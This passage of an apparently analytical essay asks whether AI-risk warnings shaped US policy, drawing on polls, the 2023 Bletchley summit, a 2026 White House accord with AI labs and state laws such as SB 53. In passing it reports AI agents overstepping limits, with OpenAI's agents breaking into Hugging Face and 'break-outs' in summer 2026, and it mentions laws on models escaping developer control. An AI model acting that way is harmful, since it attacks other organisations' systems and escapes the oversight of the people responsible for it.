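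The divide is smaller in some other polls. In Politico's, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Ortutay and Sanders report a wider gap on speed, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, well before Coxon resigned, and found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

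Advocates still have a large audience on the right. They could lose its trust, even without a failed forecast, if concern about AI becomes identified with one party, because people would then judge a warning by who usually gives it.

### Trust in the people who warn

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had "not so much," and 24% had some or a lot. Polling by Bentley University and Gallup found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, Semafor reported.

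Yet about half of respondents in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If the two samples are comparable, at least a quarter of Americans distrust AI executives but think their warnings are sincere. These views are compatible, since someone can believe that an executive is frightened and distrust that executive for building the technology anyway.

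It is therefore hard to attribute the low level of trust to alarm. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. Already, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Fear for jobs, dislike of social media companies and anger about data centers could all produce distrust without any warning about extinction.

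These figures are also about companies and their leaders. They don't measure how much the public trusts university scientists or nonprofits that warn about AI, the trust that skeptics say alarm will use up. None of the polls tracks the same people through a series of warnings to see whether they believe each one less than the last. The skeptics' prediction is plausible, and the road-salting game gives it some support, but these polls neither confirm nor refute it.

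Researchers could test whether one advocate's failed warnings reduce trust in another. They could tell a randomly chosen group about past warnings that came to nothing, such as the one about GPT-2, then show everyone the same new warning from a different speaker and compare how much each group believed it. A second version could present the earlier warnings as probabilities to half of the group and as certainties to the rest, to see whether stating the odds protects a speaker's credibility as it does a weather forecaster's. The end of 2027 also offers a natural test if someone asks people how much they trust AI forecasters before that deadline and asks the same people again afterward.

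## Whether alarm has produced policy

Advocates seek the public's attention largely because they hope governments will respond to it. Governments acted after the warnings of 2023 and again after those of 2026, but they did not impose the slowdown that the most worried advocates wanted either time. It is also hard to tell how much the warnings influenced them, because rapid changes in AI in both years gave officials other reasons to act.

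### 2023: a summit instead of a pause

The pause letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause voluntarily. No major lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. But the letter also asked for milder measures, including new regulators, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research, and governments partly met these requests.

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised President Biden that they would test their models for safety before releasing them. In October Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government. In November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each created a government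 institute to test advanced models.

Officials gave different accounts of what had influenced them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the statement on extinction in a speech a week before the summit, but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet and that Britain would not rush to regulate. In Washington, Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, had heard cloned voices, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI goes rogue. Reed's anecdotes did not include the pause letter, though they are not a full explanation of the executive order.

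The British government had also announced the taskforce that became its safety institute before the pause letter came out, and the taskforce's original purpose was largely to build up British AI. ChatGPT had already drawn ministers' attention to the technology. The warnings probably did more to turn the taskforce toward safety than to create it.

Some of these measures did not last. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a successor summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Both institutes survived under new names. In May 2026 the US institute was still testing the leading American models on a voluntary basis, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The alarm of 2023 therefore produced institutes that kept testing advanced models, but they had no power to stop a company,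 and their tests didn't prevent the break-outs in the summer of 2026.

### 2026: from a break-in to an accord

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked Washington to support tools for slowing AI development. Senior officials met almost daily in the months before and the weeks after to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

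The reaction became much more public after Coxon resigned on 8 September. By the next afternoon Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. Cruz, a Republican, agreed that guardrails were needed. On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (X and Sharma, 2026).

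On 14 September President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Two days later Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft Senate bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and overridden state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their bill for a federal program to evaluate AI systems. Senator John Kennedy proposed a "kill switch" that the companies would control, and he told Semafor that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety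 window is closing*). Senators expected none of these proposals to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had reached a standstill. The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Wanting guardrails is consistent with opposing Warner's bill, or with objecting to passing it without debate. But Cruz's objection shows that a senator's statement of alarm is a poor guide to the next vote.

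Also on 29 September, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, audit themselves, work with independent auditors and have a board committee review the results. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced any means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He still opposed federal legislation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

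The timing suggests that the accord didn't kill the bills. Semafor had published its report on the stalled talks before dawn that morning, and Kennedy had given up on a broader bill two weeks earlier. The accord may still have made it easier for Congress to do nothing after the election.

### Promises and laws

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted several deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and notes that the pledges are still voluntary. The pledge about boards has the weakest wording. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

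The binding American rules come from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

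| Measure | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accord: safety team, outside auditor, plan for technical controls | Voluntary | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Accord: minimum standards for those controls | Voluntary | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Accord: review by a board committee | Voluntary | Companies aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |
| Federal bills on frontier AI | None | Stalled before the November election |
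| California, SB 53 | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Anthropic and OpenAI can easily keep the promise to form a safety team, since both already have people who work on safety. Hiring an outside auditor could matter more, but a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they inspect, but they work to legal standards and can be sued for ignoring them, and the accord provides nothing comparable.

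A good outside auditor might have caught the security problems at OpenAI. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that employees raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them. An auditor with access to those complaints and a duty to report them could have made them harder to ignore.

It is uncertain how well the government can check AI systems itself. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The US testing institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department and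 is supposed to be independent. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the administration recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Answering to politicians may make it harder for the institute to publish inconvenient results.

The accord could become stronger. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". But none of its commitments yet requires a company to slow its AI development, and the pace of development was what most concerned Amodei, Coxon and the signers of the staff letter.

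SB 53 is already affecting a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. The class action accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. According to Duball, the plaintiffs also rely on SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. These are only allegations, but the plaintiffs could make the argument because California had passed SB 53 before the incident.

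### What else could explain the response

The Hugging Face break-in is the most obvious alternative to Coxon's thread as a cause of the accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This describes what OpenAI's agents did in July much better than it describes human extinction. Hawley and Blumenthal cited a similar event in a letter to congressional leaders, writing that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage they could do. Politicians may prefer to cite an incident because it is easier to defend than a forecast, but the accord's terms also suggest that the break-in was a cause.

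The break-in happened in July, so it doesn't explain the timing as well. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several new bipartisan efforts on AI appeared in the week after Coxon and his colleagues spoke out. Solender also credits the "doomsday warnings" with reviving older proposals, such as a kill-switch bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Most likely, the break-in determined much of what politicians wanted to prevent, and the thread made them want to act that month. Even this is uncertain, because there was more AI news after Coxon resigned. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that by 18 September security researchers had used Claude to hack into OpenAI.

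White House officials told reporters that an earlier event, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, set off days of round-the-clock alarm, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, took his concerns seriously. TechCentral.ie describes Bessent and Wiles as a middle camp that wanted companies to voluntarily show the government new models before release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp was more concerned that China would get hold of the technology.

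The idea of a voluntary arrangement predates both the break-in and Coxon's thread. The administration had drafted an executive order on voluntary testing by May, two months before the break-in. Critics who associated the order with "doomers" helped to derail it, although technology companies broadly supported testing. The episode suggests that alarm can reduce support for even a modest measure when opponents link it to people who predict extinction.

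Mythos complicates the comparison between warnings and incidents because it was partly both. Anthropic warned that the model was dangerous, but officials could also examine the software flaws it had found. Advocates can fairly count this as a warning that governments heeded. But it was very different from a p(doom), so its success is weak evidence that officials respond to forecasts of extinction.

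The midterm elections gave Trump a reason to act in September. Data centers had become unpopular, which The Straits Times noted was a problem for Republicans. Hashim and colleagues argued that Trump's dismissal of AI risk was bad politics as well as bad policy. The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that they were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. A record of voluntary safety work might help them with a less friendly Congress.

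Anger about data centers and jobs probably explains less about what Trump did than about why he wanted to be seen doing something. An audit of an AI model won't lower anyone's electricity bill or save a job. He responded to that anger more directly at the signing, where he defended data centers and said that technology companies would make "massive contributions" to the communities around them. The administration also kept working on the accord after the election and set its first deadlines a month later. This makes it less likely that the accord was only a campaign gesture, though setting a deadline for a voluntary promise takes a government very little effort.

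State laws may also have pushed the companies toward the accord. The Illinois law will require the largest developers to pay for annual audits from 2028, so promising to hire an auditor a year or so earlier costs them less than it seems. Companies facing different rules in several states also have a reason to want one federal standard, which the Senate draft described by Stan would have given them.

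The break-in can't explain the state laws. California and New York had passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in the month of the break-in, after the legislature had approved it. California's law, SB 53, grew fairly clearly out of the warnings. State Senator Scott Wiener had first proposed SB 1047, which a group linked to the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. After vetoing it, Governor Newsom asked experts for the advice that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener then wrote SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which would be hard to explain without the advocates, covers a model that escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

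### Cheap promises or ideas on the shelf

Skeptics can say that, as they expected, alarm has produced voluntary promises and rules that suit the largest companies. The companies signed an agreement that nobody can enforce. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. State legislation also became milder before it was adopted. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, while SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires neither. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, which the governor negotiated down to $1 million. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harm would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race dynamics.

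This account is convincing about how weak the accord is but less convincing about who made it weak. Amodei had publicly asked for a slowdown, several of his main rivals had agreed, and Hashim and colleagues describe AI leaders as calling for urgent federal legislation. They got neither a slowdown nor a law. If the largest companies had dictated the policy and had meant what they said, Trump would have supported a law. A skeptic could reply that the companies publicly asked for rules they knew they wouldn't get. That is possible, but it would need evidence from their lobbying. A simpler explanation is that Trump, who had opposed regulation all along, chose the least demanding response available.

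Advocates prefer to see the years of warning as preparation that made proposals available for use in a crisis. The economist Milton Friedman wrote that in a crisis, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Solender makes a related point about Congress, where the parties now cooperate mostly after crises. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill in September 2025, before the break-in. The pause letter had called for audits in 2023, and Casper and colleagues had included independent assessments in their list of fifteen measures. In the December statement, the companies promise to monitor the "alignment" of their models, a technical term that advocates had spent years explaining to officials.

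This is good evidence that advocates supplied some of the vocabulary and many of the proposals, but weaker evidence that nothing similar would have happened without them. Auditing is an ordinary response to scandals in banking and accounting, and an official who had never heard of AI risk might well have suggested it after July. Proposals prepared in advance can also become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force. Johnson opposes heavy regulation and may have found this argument convenient, but a proposal written for chatbots could easily fail to address the problems of autonomous agents.

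The two accounts can both be right. Advocates may have provided most of the options, while the president and the companies picked one that required little of them. In that case, more alarm would not necessarily produce stronger policy, because too few people had both the power and the will to choose a stronger option.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Comparing American states offers the best chance of measuring how much the earlier warnings mattered. Every state learned of the Hugging Face break-in at about the same time, but only some had already debated a bill on frontier AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of those states passing an AI safety law in a given session rises from 10% before the break-in to 40% after it, while the share in similar states with no earlier bill rises from 5% to 15%. The break-in could explain the 10-point rise in the states with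 no earlier bill. The additional 20 points in the states that had debated one would suggest that earlier work had made legislators readier to act.

Researchers would have to match the states carefully, since California and New York have large technology or financial industries and Democratic legislatures. Even then, the states that had debated bills might have had legislators who would react strongly to any incident. Researchers could check for this by looking at how these legislatures respond to dangers that AI-risk advocates have never campaigned about.

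Evidence from other countries can help test the effect of the midterms. Their officials read the same news about OpenAI's agents and Coxon but had no congressional election to worry about. If governments in Europe and Asia also tightened their rules that autumn, American electoral politics can't be the main reason everywhere. The Straits Times reported that Singapore had proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety, which fits this possibility, though a single proposal is weak evidence. A researcher would also have to account for work already under way, such as the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT and before either wave of alarm.

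Comparing incidents over time could show what happens when one occurs without years of prior warnings. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Congress held a hearing but passed no new law, and no president summoned the heads of the industry to sign an accord. This slightly favors the advocates, because there had been no comparable campaign about security updates. But the outage was an accident with a known fix, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Congress also hadn't passed a law in 2026.

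The most direct evidence is probably in the White House's files. Historians may eventually be able to compare the order that the administration drafted in May with the accord that Trump signed in September. Any clause already in the May draft can't have come from the break-in or from Coxon's thread. If the promise about hacking first appeared in August, the break-in is the likely source. If officials began drafting the accord only after 8 September, there would be a stronger case that Coxon prompted it.
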